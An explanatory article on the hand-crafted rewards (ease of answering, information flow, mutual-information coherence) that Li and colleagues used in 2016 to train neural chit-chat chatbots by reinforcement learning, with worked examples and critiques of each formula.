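# Hand-crafted conversational rewards for neural chit-chat chatbots

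## Why were early neural chatbots dull, and what was reinforcement learning meant to change?

A hand-crafted conversational reward is a formula that scores a chatbot's reply without any person reading it. Developers use such scores in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues at Stanford, Ohio State University and Microsoft Research applied the idea to neural chit-chat chatbots, which are neural networks that make conversation for its own sake rather than to complete a task for the user. They wrote formulas to score how easy a reply is to answer, whether it adds something new and how well it fits what came before, then trained a chatbot on these scores by having two simulated speakers talk to each other.

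ELIZA, a chit-chat program from 1966, searched the user's sentence for a keyword and applied a rule that turned the sentence into a reply. Later systems searched recorded conversations and copied the reply that seemed to fit best. Jiwei Li, the first author of the 2016 paper, reviews both kinds in his Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), and finds them too rigid because the rules multiply as the system grows and a copied reply cannot follow the finer differences between conversations. Neural networks could instead compose a new reply each time.

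### How a seq2seq chatbot learns to reply

The usual network for the job was the sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model, which reads one text and writes another word by word. Engineers had first used it for translation. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied it to dialogue with almost no change. If one person says "ABC" and the other replies "WXYZ", the network trains on mapping the first string to the second. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the message and the words of the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply Y to a message X is the product of these steps:

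p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to make this product as high as possible for the replies that people actually gave. When the chatbot is in use, it has no human reply to follow, so the program feeds each word it produces back into the network to get the next one. The simplest procedure picks the most probable word every time. Beam search, which is more thorough, keeps several unfinished replies, extends each of them, and retains the most probable few.

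Vinyals and Le trained one model on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Subtitles do not show who is speaking, so they treated every sentence as a reply to the one before it, although the same character may have spoken both. The model could say that a cat has four legs and repeat back a name the user had just mentioned. But it said it was a lawyer when asked for its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le concede in their abstract that the model was "optimizing the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information over a longer stretch, while the network only predicts what comes next.

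The most visible symptom was the dull response, a reply such as "I don't know" that fits almost any message and gives the other speaker nothing to answer. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists the replies that a seq2seq model ranked highest after training on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. The scores are average log-probabilities, so a score nearer zero means a more probable reply. For "How old are you?", "I don't know" ranked first at −0.79, followed by "I'm fine" at −1.06. Sensible answers ranked much lower, with "Twenty-five" at −1.64 and "Five" at −1.66.

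Suppose a hundred film characters are asked their age. Ten say "I don't know", and ninety each give a different age. A model that fits these data perfectly gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.10 and each age a probability of 0.01. A search for the most probable reply will then return "I don't know", even though nine characters in ten gave their age. This happens because the probability of a specific answer is divided among many possible replies, while the same stock phrase gets some probability after every kind of question.

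### Data, objective or decoding?

In that example, the corpus contains a common stock phrase, training makes the model match the corpus, and decoding (the procedure that picks the words of the reply) chooses the most likely option. All three are needed to produce the dull reply, and researchers have blamed each of them.

Early neural chatbots may have been dull partly because of their training data. In the subtitle corpus used by Li and colleagues (2015), 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know", a high share for such a varied collection. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues suggested further causes in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (2015). With too few examples (they had about 196,000 three-turn dialogues), a model may learn only the most common utterances. Most tokens in a dialogue are punctuation marks and pronouns, and since every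 token counts equally in training, the words that carry the topic have little influence. The context may also be too short to determine a reply. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) reports a related conjecture, that the message itself often contains too little information for a reply.

Serban and colleagues also reported the most direct evidence that decoding made replies dull. When they used beam search to find the most probable next turn, most of the replies were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". When they instead drew replies at random according to the same model's probabilities, the replies contained many topic-specific words and often stayed on the subject. They gave no count or rating of the sampled replies, so this description rests on their own reading. The network and the data were the same, so the difference must come from how the program chose its words. *Generating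 More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018) also attributed dull replies to decoding. The most predictable output is a good choice in translation, where the two texts mean the same thing, but a remark in conversation has many acceptable answers. The paper changed only the decoding rule, and human judges found the resulting replies richer in content than those of two rival methods.

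The complaint about the objective is that p(Y | X) measures only how well the reply follows from the message. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, point out that this favours replies which are probable whatever the message was. The mutual information model that Li and colleagues proposed in 2015 therefore also measures how well the message can be predicted from the reply. But they kept maximum-likelihood training and applied the new criterion only when choosing among finished candidates, so the "wrong objective" and "wrong decoding" explanations overlap more than their labels suggest.

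Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, surveyed the problem and sorted the explanations differently:

| Diagnosis | What goes wrong | Remedy, and their view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of variability | The model has no source of variation in what it produces | Add a random variable; the randomness does the work and the underlying model stays as dull as before |
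| Improper objective | The most probable reply wins, however generic | Mutual information; elegant in theory, but it needs a second model, a wide beam search and extra weights that the model does not learn from the training data |
| Weak conditional signal | The message has too little influence on the reply | Better attention to all parts of the message; it complements the other remedies |
| Over-confidence | Probability piles up on a single next word, more so as the reply goes on | Penalise overly certain predictions; nobody had published a test of this |

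The last diagnosis is their own, and they support it with plots of word probabilities for replies to one message. The probability of the most likely word tends to climb from word to word, and the replies end in repetition or irrelevance. This illustrates the idea but doesn't show that over-confidence causes dullness in general. They expected each diagnosis to account for part of the problem.

Later papers did not agree on a single cause of dull replies. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) attributes them to the frequency of generic replies in the training data and to beam search. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) attributes them to that same frequency and to the maximum-likelihood objective. It adds that the 2015 remedy, raising mutual information, often did not make replies more informative or engaging.

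### Conversations that stop moving

Li and colleagues argued in 2016 that a chatbot could fail over the course of a conversation as well as in single replies. They illustrated this with two simulated dialogues. In each, they supplied the opening line and let two agents continue on their own.

In one dialogue, an agent asks "Where are you going?" and the other says it is going to the restroom. The first replies "See you later", and the two repeat that line for the rest of the printed dialogue. The other dialogue opens with a question about age. The second agent answers "I'm 16", the first asks "16?", and the second says "I don't know what you are talking about." The first replies "You don't know what you are saying", and the agents keep repeating those last two sentences to each other.

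Li and colleagues blame the fourth turn of the age dialogue because it "offers no way of continuing the conversation". For comparison, they cite the rule in improvised comedy that a performer accepts what a partner has said and adds to it. Their introduction presents the loops as a fault of seq2seq models trained by maximum likelihood, but the table attributes both dialogues to the mutual information model, which its designers built to avoid dull replies. If anything, this helps their argument, because choosing better individual replies had not kept the conversation going. Two sample dialogues cannot show how often conversations failed this way.

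Early neural chatbots could stall or loop because training split each conversation into separate examples. The third and fourth turns made one example, and the fourth and fifth made another. In the first, a reply scored well if it resembled what a film character said at that point. In the second, the fourth turn was a fixed input, so if the fifth turn was a dead end, training did not correct the reply that caused it. Each step of a loop could also score well, since "See you later" is a likely answer to "See you later". In use, the chatbot's own output became part of the context for its next reply, which never happens in a corpus of human conversation.

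### Replies as decisions

Reinforcement learning treats the conversation as a series of decisions. Four terms describe it, and Li and colleagues define them for dialogue as follows:

- The state is what the chatbot has to go on when it replies, here the previous two turns.
- An action is a complete reply. There are infinitely many, since a reply can have any length.
- The policy is the chatbot itself, seen as a probability distribution over replies given the state. It is the same kind of seq2seq network as before.
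- The reward is a number that the chatbot receives for each reply.

Training aims to maximize the expected total reward over the whole dialogue, so a bad fifth turn can count against the fourth.

The rule that changes the network is a policy gradient, and the version used here is called REINFORCE. The chatbot samples a reply, the conversation runs on, and the program adds up the reward. If the total is above a baseline, typically the average of earlier rewards, the update makes that reply more probable in that state. If the total is below the baseline, the update makes it less probable. As a formula, each update follows

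(reward − baseline) × ∇ log p(reply | state),

where ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the network's parameters to raise the probability of the reply.

In a simplified version of the age dialogue, only two replies to "16?" exist. The policy gives "I don't know what you are talking about" a probability of 0.6 and "Why do you ask?" a probability of 0.4. The evasive reply leads to a loop and a total reward of 0, while the question leads to a longer exchange and a total of 1. The average reward is then 0.4, which serves as the baseline. If the chatbot samples the question, its reward is 0.6 above the baseline, and one update (in the simplest two-reply policy, with a step size of 1) raises the question's probability from 0.40 to about 0.49. If the chatbot samples the evasive reply, the reward is 0.4 below the baseline, and the update lowers that reply's probability, which raises the question's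 to about 0.44. The baseline makes the updates less erratic and, as the dissertation shows, does not bias them on average.

Unlike maximum-likelihood training, which needs a human reply to imitate, a policy gradient needs only a numerical reward for the reply the model generates. The difficulty is then deciding where that reward comes from.

### A conversation without a task

For some dialogue systems, choosing a reward was easy, and developers had used reinforcement learning on them for years. A flight-booking system, for example, fills in a form with slots for the traveller, the date and the destination. The task is complete when every slot has a value. A program can check this and reward the system for finishing in few turns.

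Chit-chat has no such form. People don't start a casual conversation with a goal that software could check at the end, and Gao and colleagues name the lack of a well-defined measure of success as a main challenge for reinforcement learning in this setting. The nearest substitute in their survey is engagement, which they measure by the number of turns in a session. This measure favors long conversations, whereas the booking system's measure favors short ones. It is also meaningful only when the chatbot's partner is a person who can get bored and leave.

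Training takes thousands or tens of thousands of turns, and Gao and colleagues call that many turns with real users prohibitively expensive. So researchers used a simulated partner in place of the user and a formula in place of the user's opinion. Li and colleagues describe their formulas as "simple heuristic approximations" to what makes a conversation good. These formulas calculated ease of answering, novelty and coherence from the text of the dialogue, without human ratings.

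## How were "easy to answer" and "says something new" written as rewards?

Li and colleagues combined three formulas into one reward, and two of them are about keeping a conversation going. The ease-of-answering reward (r1) is high when the other speaker is unlikely to give a dull response next. The information-flow reward (r2) is high when a speaker's new turn differs from their previous one.

### Ease of answering

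The idea behind r1 comes from research on human conversation. Linguists call the constraints a turn places on the next turn its forward-looking function. In *Opening up Closings* (1973), the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks described the strictest kind of constraint, which they called the adjacency pair. It consists of two consecutive turns by different speakers, in which the first calls for a second of a matching type. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. Someone who wants another person to talk about a subject can therefore ask a question about it.

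Other turns constrain the next speaker less tightly. In an example from *Conversation analysis*, a person hears "Someone just vandalized my car" and has to decide whether this is a complaint, a request for help or an excuse for being late. Offering help, expressing sympathy and forgiving the speaker each show a different decision. The other work that Li and colleagues cite, *On the semantics and pragmatics of linguistic feedback* (Allwood, Nivre and Ahlsén, 1992), is about how speakers let each other know whether they have perceived and understood what the other said, and what they think of it.

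A program that scored forward-looking function directly would have to recognise questions, offers and complaints, and then judge what each of them calls for. Li and colleagues took a shortcut. They wrote a list of eight dull responses that they and other researchers had often seen from seq2seq chatbots, and measured how improbable these were as the next turn. They print only two of the eight, "I don't know what you are talking about" and "I have no idea". The formula is

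r1 = −(1/N_S) × Σ (1/N_s) × log p_seq2seq(s | a),

where the sum runs over every dull response s on the list, and

- a is the reply that the chatbot has just produced;
- N_S is the number of dull responses on the list, here eight;
- N_s is the number of words in the dull response s;
- p_seq2seq(s | a) is the probability that a seq2seq model gives to s as the answer to a;
- log is the natural logarithm, which is zero for a probability of 1 and falls without limit as the probability nears zero.

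Suppose "I don't know" is on the list and has a probability of 0.008 after some reply. The logarithm of 0.008 is −4.83. Dividing by the phrase's three words and reversing the sign gives a contribution of 1.61. If the probability were 0.000001, the logarithm would be −13.82 and the contribution 4.61. The reward r1 is the average of eight such contributions, so this change would raise r1 by about 0.37.

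The reward divides by length because a phrase's probability shrinks with every word. If each word has a probability of 0.2, then "I don't know" has a probability of 0.008, while the eight-word "I don't know what you are talking about" has a probability of 0.0000026. Since the words are equally likely in both phrases, both contribute 1.61 after the division.

Using probabilities gives every reply a graded score. A reward based only on whether the simulated partner's answer was on the list would give most replies the same score, because a phrase with a probability of 0.008 would come up only about once in 125 tries.

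### A dull model as the judge of dullness

The probabilities in r1 come from the seq2seq model trained with maximum likelihood, which stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues stress that this is a different model from the policy, which keeps changing. If r1 used the policy's probabilities, it could rise simply because the policy had learned to give the eight phrases a low probability after any message. Because the scoring model is fixed, the chatbot can raise r1 only by changing what it says.

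The fixed model is an odd substitute for a listener, though. It learned from film subtitles, and its best-known fault is giving dull responses to nearly everything. A low r1 may therefore mean that a remark is hard to answer, or only that this model lacks a good response to it. Dull responses are also sometimes appropriate. "I don't know what you are talking about" is the kind of feedback about understanding that Allwood and colleagues studied, and a person who can't follow the conversation ought to say so.

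The formula also leaves out the context. The probability p(s | a) depends on the reply alone, although Li and colleagues trained their seq2seq model to predict each line from the two before it. This matters for short replies such as "why?". Li and colleagues gave it as an example of a bad opening line for the simulated dialogues, since nobody could tell how to go on from it. But in one of their printed samples, the trained chatbot answers "I don't want to go home tonight" with "Why?", which is a good reply there and one that anyone could answer. r1 gives both the same score.

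The formula for r1 has two more weaknesses. First, the logarithm rewards equal ratios equally. Cutting the probability of "I don't know" from 0.08 to 0.008 adds 0.77 to that phrase's contribution, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million, a difference no partner would notice. Second, averaging over the list can put replies in the wrong order. If one dull response is almost certain after a reply, it contributes about 0, and if the other seven are very improbable and contribute 5 each, the reply's r1 is about 4.4. Another reply, after which all eight contribute 3.5, gets a lower r1 of 3.5, although the chance of hearing any of the eight after it is below 0.03% if each has at least three words. Adding up the eight probabilities before taking the logarithm would have ranked these two replies correctly.

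### Can eight phrases stand for all dull responses?

This misordering does little harm if the probabilities of dull responses rise and fall together. Li and colleagues also need that assumption because people can be dull in far more than eight ways. They argue that the model probably represents many other dull responses with vectors close to those of the eight listed, so a chatbot that avoids the eight will tend to avoid the others too, but they don't report measuring this.

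The assumption is sound for phrases that begin alike. The probability of a reply is a product over its words, so "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about" share their first three factors, and a message that lowers those factors lowers the probability of both. The assumption is much weaker for phrases with different words. "See you later", the line on which one of the simulated dialogues in the 2016 paper got stuck, has no word in common with "I have no idea". Closeness in vector space doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of two phrases fall together, because the vectors represent text given to the model as input, while r1 depends on the probability of text the model might generate. Probabilities must also add up to one, so when the eight listed phrases become less probable, other replies become more probable, and some of these may be just as dull.

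The formula scores what is likely to come after the chatbot's reply, so a chatbot that says "I have no idea" gets a low r1 only if the seq2seq model tends to answer that line with another dull response. This is plausible, and it happened in the dialogue about the sixteen-year-old, but it is an extra assumption. A direct test of the list would check, over many messages, whether the probabilities of dull replies that are not on it rise and fall with those of the eight that are. Both sample dialogues that Li and colleagues print from their trained chatbot still arrive at "I don't know what you are talking about", which is on the list, and this is a little evidence against relying on the list.

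### Saying something new

A chatbot could score well on r1 by asking the same easy question over and over. The second formula works against this. A program runs the encoder, the part of the seq2seq network that reads text, on two consecutive turns by the same speaker. The encoder turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the program measures the angle between the two vectors by its cosine. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In symbols,

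r2 = −log cos(h, h′), with cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ × ‖h′‖),

where h is the vector for the speaker's previous turn and h′ the vector for the new one. The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real encoder vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (2, 1) and (1, 2) the numerator is 4, each length is √5, the cosine is 4/5, and r2 is 0.22.

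The formula that Li and colleagues print has a slip. After writing out the fraction, they put a second "cos" in front of it, so that a reader who follows the symbols would take the cosine of the cosine. The same slip recurs in *Teaching Machines to Converse*. It looks harmless, but it reverses the reward:

| Cosine between the two turns | r2 as the text describes it | r2 with the extra "cos" |
|---|---|---|
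| 1 (identical turns) | 0 | 0.616 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.005 |

Under the last column's version, a chatbot would get the highest reward by repeating itself. The authors describe the reward as "the negative log of the cosine similarity", so the middle column shows what they intended.

The intended formula also has a problem when the turns are very different. The reward grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero, reaching 4.6 at a cosine of 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001. Since a higher reward means a larger training update, a single reply almost at right angles to the previous turn could outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. At zero or below, the logarithm is undefined. Encoder vectors of this kind can contain negative numbers, so the cosine could be negative, and Li and colleagues do not explain what their program did in that case. One minus the cosine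 would have been safer, since it is always defined and never exceeds 2.

It is also unclear how well the cosine measures new information. The encoder learned to produce vectors that help predict the next line of a film. Two sentences that invite the same kind of answer, such as "I'm going to Paris" and "I'm going to Rome", may therefore get similar vectors even though their content differs. Changing the subject lowers the cosine more reliably than adding a new fact about the same subject.

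The simulated dialogues that stalled in the 2016 paper show what r2 does and doesn't penalise. In the restroom dialogue, the first agent says "See you later" twice in a row, so its second farewell gets an r2 of 0, the lowest possible value. An agent in the age dialogue also gets 0 as soon as it repeats its line. But the turn that stalled the age dialogue, the first "I don't know what you are talking about", would score well on r2 because it is quite different from the same agent's previous turn, "I'm 16". Only r1 could penalise it. In the restroom dialogue, the second agent's first "See you later" echoes its partner, but r2 doesn't penalise that either, because r2 compares each speaker only with itself.

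The comparison also goes back only one turn, so a speaker who alternates between "What's your name?" and "Do you like football?" could keep getting a high r2 indefinitely. Li and colleagues found such cycles in their trained chatbot and attributed them to the short conversation history their method uses.

### Four hard cases

Li and colleagues give no scores for single replies, so the cases below apply the formulas to replies that a sensible listener would have a clear opinion about.

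"Why did you lie to your sister about the money?" has a strong forward-looking function because it gives the other person something definite to answer. In a film, however, the person accused may well reply "I don't know what you are talking about", and a model trained on subtitles may have learned to expect that reply. If so, r1 is lower for this question than for something like "What's yours?" Other questions that could well draw an "I have no idea" also get a low r1, including many that make a conversation interesting, so the formula favours questions that the partner can answer without thinking.

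The r1 score is harder to predict for a string of nonsense such as "lamp seven the of green". A person would answer that they had no idea what it meant, and if the seq2seq model did the same, r1 would be low, as it should be. But the model has seen few such strings, and its training doesn't determine how it responds to them. This uncertainty is dangerous in reinforcement learning because the policy moves toward whatever scores high, so it could learn to produce nonsense even if only some nonsense scores well. The other formula doesn't prevent this, because nonsense will usually differ from the speaker's last turn. Li and colleagues introduced their coherence reward to avoid replies that are "highly rewarded but are ungrammatical or not coherent".

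Speakers sometimes need to repeat themselves to correct a misunderstanding, to insist, or because the partner has asked the same question again, and r2 gives them little reward for it. If the partner says "Sorry, when does the train leave?", the right answer is to say "The train leaves at nine" a second time. That repetition earns an r2 of 0, while a remark about football whose cosine with the earlier turn is 0.1 earns 2.3.

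The purpose of r1 is narrower than the idea it came from, as a polite goodbye shows. For Schegloff and Sacks, a goodbye is the first half of an adjacency pair. It constrains the next turn as tightly as a question does, but once the other person has returned it, nobody owes a further turn. So a turn can have a strong forward-looking function and still end the conversation. The r1 score of a goodbye depends on the six phrases that Li and colleagues do not print. If these include "See you later" or "Goodbye", r1 is low for a farewell even when it is time to leave. If not, a farewell may score well at any point, including the second turn, since the likely answer is another farewell. Because two simulated agents never end the conversation, each has to keep talking after the goodbyes, and r2 pushes it to say something new.

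Schegloff and Sacks also describe remarks that look empty but serve a purpose. A speaker who says only "O.K." or "We-ell" at the end of a topic adds nothing to it and lets the other person raise a new subject or end the conversation. In one conversation with an 85-page transcript, the first such remark comes on page 20. A reward based on a turn's wording can't easily distinguish this "O.K." from a dull one.

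### The opposite formula

Khandelwal (2021), in *WeaSuLπ*, started from nearly the same aim as r2 and arrived at a formula that pulls the other way. This later chatbot also trained by talking to a simulated partner, and three trained modules scored its replies. The module called Consistent Flow was meant to keep the agent adding information so that the conversation moved forward. It uses the cosine g between the agent's last two turns, but it compares this with the cosine for a randomly chosen utterance v:

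loss = max(0, Δ − g(previous turn, new turn) + g(previous turn, v)).

The module learns by minimizing the loss, which reaches its lowest value, 0, when an agent's consecutive turns are more alike than a random pair by at least the margin Δ. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the cosine with the random utterance is 0.1. If two consecutive turns have a cosine of 0.9, the loss is 0, but the reward r2 is only 0.105. If their cosine is 0.1, the loss rises to 0.5, but r2 also rises, to 2.303.

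In good conversation, a speaker's successive turns are usually related but seldom the same, and each formula captures only one of these qualities. r2 gives a reply more reward the further it drifts from the speaker's last turn, so a complete change of subject scores highest. A word-for-word repetition fully satisfies Consistent Flow. Khandelwal handles repetition with a separate rule, which ends a simulated dialogue when two consecutive utterances match by more than 80%. Another rule ends it when the agent produces one of nine stock dull phrases. Li and colleagues had used almost the same two rules, with eight phrases, but to decide when a test dialogue was over.

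The Consistent Flow score also becomes a reward less directly. Replies that score at least 0.8 on all three modules go into the top category, those between 0.6 and 0.8 into the next, and the rest into the lowest. Another network then learns from these categories to estimate the reward. The thresholds remove one fault of r2, because an unusually high score on one module can't make up for poor scores on the others.

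Khandelwal asked three native speakers to compare 200 simulated conversations with those of a baseline model. On a collection of everyday dialogues, they preferred the new chatbot in 76% of cases and the baseline in 13%. On a second collection, the figures were 71% and 17%. These results do not show that rewarding related turns works better than penalising similar ones, because the new chatbot also had a different network, two other modules and a learned reward. Khandelwal does not report a version with only Consistent Flow removed.

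## What does the mutual-information reward measure?

A reply can be easy to answer and unlike the speaker's last turn, yet unrelated to what the partner just said. To discourage such replies, Li and colleagues added a third reward in 2016, semantic coherence (r3), which they describe as the mutual information between the reply and the previous turns. The idea came from the chatbot they had built in 2015 to avoid dull replies.

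### The 2015 formulas

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated. For a message S and a reply T it is

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T))] = log p(T | S) − log p(T),

where p(T) is the probability of the reply when nobody knows the message. The score is positive if the message makes the reply more likely and zero if it makes no difference. Mutual information in the strict sense is the average of this score over all pairs, but the 2015 paper uses the name for the score of a single pair.

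Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.10 after "How old are you?" and 0.05 after messages in general. Its score is log 2, or 0.69. If "Thirty" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.0001 in general, its score is log 100, or 4.61. The specific answer scores higher, although it is ten times less likely to follow the question.

Li and colleagues put a weight λ on the second term to control how heavily the formula penalises common replies:

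log p(T | S) − λ log p(T).

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary likelihood, and with λ = 1 it is pointwise mutual information. Bayes' theorem allows a second version. It equates log p(T) with log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T). Substituting this, and dropping log p(S) because it is the same for every candidate reply, gives

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T).

The new quantity, p(S | T), is the backward probability, or how likely the message is given the reply. To estimate it, Li and colleagues trained a second seq2seq model on the same data with messages and replies swapped. Since "I don't know" can follow almost anything, the backward model spreads its probability thinly over many possible messages. "Thirty" fits fewer messages, so each of those can get more. At λ = 1 the forward term disappears, so pointwise mutual information ranks replies by their backward probability alone.

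The two formulas are mathematically equal but caused different problems in use. A program can compute the first one word by word, because p(T) is a product over the words of the reply. But it penalises fluent sentences as well as dull ones, so the chatbot tended to pick ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues fixed this by penalising only the first few words, reasoning that these largely determine the rest of the sentence and that the ungrammatical parts usually came later.

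### Why the backward term needs the whole reply

The backward model estimates the probability of the message given a finished reply. When the chatbot has written only "I", there is no finished reply yet, and the program can't try every way of completing it, because a 20,000-word vocabulary allows about 10⁴³ ten-word strings.

Li and colleagues therefore used the second formula only for reranking. The ordinary seq2seq model produced a long list of finished replies by beam search, keeping 200 unfinished replies at each step. They then reordered the list by a weighted sum of the forward log-probability, the backward log-probability and the reply's length. Reranking can only choose among the replies on the list, so it doesn't help if the ordinary model has already discarded every interesting one.

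In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) tried using the backward probability while the reply was still being generated. They trained models to predict the full message from an unfinished reply, for instance "what's your name" from "my name", and added the prediction to the score of each next word. On film subtitles this method scored 1.87 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with a human one, against 1.72 for reranking. The advantage was larger for replies of more than eight words (1.52 against 1.34) than for shorter ones (2.13 against 2.10), as one would expect if long lists of long replies differ mostly in punctuation. But on the longer replies, standard beam search, which uses no mutual information, scored higher than both methods, at 1.58.

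*Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* (2020) avoids this problem by using a model that generates each word independently of the others, so the mutual information splits into a separate score for every word.

### How well did reranking work?

The 2015 tests used Twitter conversations and film scripts. The diversity figure below is the number of different two-word sequences in the replies, divided by the total number of words.

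| Method | BLEU, Twitter | Diversity, Twitter | BLEU, film | Diversity, film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq, beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Penalty on common replies | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Reranking by backward probability | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Both methods beat the seq2seq model on both collections, though some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports the film gain from reranking as 28.2%, but a rise from 1.28 to 1.44 is 12.5%, and elsewhere it gives the Twitter score as 5.90. Reranking helped less on film dialogue because the lists of candidate replies were already so dull. Four phrases, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the seq2seq model's replies there.

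Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair. Reranking gained 0.11 over the seq2seq model (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, reranking won about 11 percentage points more comparisons than it lost. The researchers told judges to prefer replies that were specific to the message over generic ones, which the formula also favours. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the formula produced more specific replies than that people liked the chatbot better.

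Later comparisons differ on the size of the benefit. In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018), Zhang, Galley and colleagues rebuilt the method on a different network and had seven judges compare replies to each of 600 Reddit messages. The judges preferred reranking to the plain seq2seq model by only 51.0% to 49.0% for informativeness and 51.8% to 48.2% for relevance.

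The method did better with a stronger model. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) trained a much larger chatbot on 147 million Reddit exchanges. For each message, the researchers drew 16 replies at random and kept the one with the highest backward probability. Judges preferred these replies to the same chatbot's ordinary output by 54% to 41% for informativeness and 52% to 40% for relevance. Random sampling probably helped, since it gives the backward model more varied candidates than beam search does. The judges also found the reranked replies slightly more informative than replies written by people (50% to 46%). The researchers attributed this to erratic human replies and internet jokes that the judges didn't know.

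### The formula for r3

In 2016 Li and colleagues turned the reranking score into a reward:

r3 = (1/N_a) × log p_seq2seq(a | c) + (1/N_q) × log p_backward(q | a),

where

- a is again the chatbot's reply, and N_a is its number of words;
- c is the context, made up of the previous two turns;
- q is the partner's last turn, the message that a answers, and N_q is its number of words;
- p_seq2seq(a | c) is the probability of the reply given the context, according to the seq2seq model trained by maximum likelihood;
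- p_backward(q | a) is the probability of the message given the reply, according to the backward model.

The forward term is the average log-probability of a word in the reply, and the backward term is the average log-probability of a word in the message. If a typical word has a probability of 0.135 in both, each term is −2 and r3 is −4. A probability can't exceed 1, so r3 is never above zero, whereas r1 and r2 are usually positive.

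Requiring a complete reply is less of a problem here than in decoding, because reinforcement learning scores only finished replies. Li and colleagues first used r3 as the only reward in a pre-training stage, then as one part of the reward for the two-agent simulation.

### Is r3 really mutual information?

Leave out the division by length for a moment, and let the context be just the message S. Bayes' theorem then gives

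log p(T | S) + log p(S | T) = 2 × pointwise mutual information + log p(T) + log p(S).

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, but log p(T) is higher for common replies, so the sum still favours them, though less than plain likelihood does. Suppose reply A is 100 times as common as reply B. The two get the same score if the message raises A's probability by a factor ten times smaller than it raises B's, even though A is then less specific to the message.

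Dividing by length also breaks the identity, because the two logarithms no longer have equal weights and their relative weight changes from one reply to the next. The weights have the same ratio as in the 2015 formula with λ = N_a / (N_a + N_q), although that formula used a single λ for all replies. For a four-word message, this λ is 0.2 for a one-word reply and 0.83 for a twenty-word reply.

The table extends the invented example, assuming that "How old are you?" has a probability of 0.001 as a message.

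| | "I don't know" | "Thirty" | "I turned thirty on Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reply in general | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Probability of the reply after the question | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| Probability of the question given the reply | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.69 | 4.61 | 6.21 |
| Sum of the two log-probabilities | −8.52 | −6.91 | −12.90 |
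| r3 | −2.32 | −5.18 | −2.61 |

Pointwise mutual information ranks "I turned thirty on Tuesday" first and "I don't know" last. The sum of log-probabilities puts "Thirty" first but moves "I don't know" ahead of the longest answer. Dividing by length puts "I don't know" first, because its improbability is smaller than that of "Thirty" and is spread over three words instead of one. These numbers are made up, and other numbers would give a different order, but they show that r3 can give the highest score to the reply that mutual information was supposed to demote.

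r3 also departs from the identity in two smaller ways. Its forward term depends on the previous two turns and its backward term on only one of them, so the two terms don't describe the same pair of texts. The probabilities also come from two separately trained networks, so they may not be consistent with each other as Bayes' theorem requires.

The name "semantic coherence" suits the formula better than "mutual information" does, because the forward term also penalizes garbled replies, whose words are improbable after the context. Mutual information alone would do this poorly. A garbled sentence has a tiny p(T), so even a slight connection with the message can give it a high pointwise mutual information. The drawback is that the forward term is the same likelihood that made seq2seq chatbots dull.

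Even exact mutual information would not guarantee a coherent reply. *Human-like informative conversations* (Paranjape and Manning, 2021) studied a chatbot that received the conversation and a fact to include in its reply. In one example, a reply that copied most of the fact word for word scored 150 on pointwise mutual information, while a reply that first responded to the partner scored 87. The copied reply was closely tied to the fact rather than to the conversation. Paranjape and Manning then measured only the information that came from the conversation, and replaced some of the highest-scoring replies with others that did better on this measure. Judges preferred the replacements 60% of the time.

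Repeating the partner's message can also earn a high score, at least on the backward term, because a copy makes the original very easy to guess.

### A lower bound on mutual information

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) objected that the hand-set λ made the 2015 score something other than mutual information. Instead of reranking, they trained the chatbot directly on a quantity that mutual information can never fall below. In their derivation,

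I(S, T) = H(S) + E[KL] + E[log q(S | T)] ≥ E[log q(S | T)].

I(S, T) is the mutual information between messages and the chatbot's own replies, and E is an average over both. H(S) is the entropy of the messages, which measures how uncertain they are before anyone sees a reply. The backward model is q, and KL measures how far q is from the true distribution of messages given the chatbot's replies. Neither H(S) nor KL can be negative, so dropping them leaves a lower bound on I(S, T). It is called a variational bound because it holds for any q and becomes tighter as q improves. The reward for a reply is then log q(S | T), and the backward model keeps learning alongside the chatbot.

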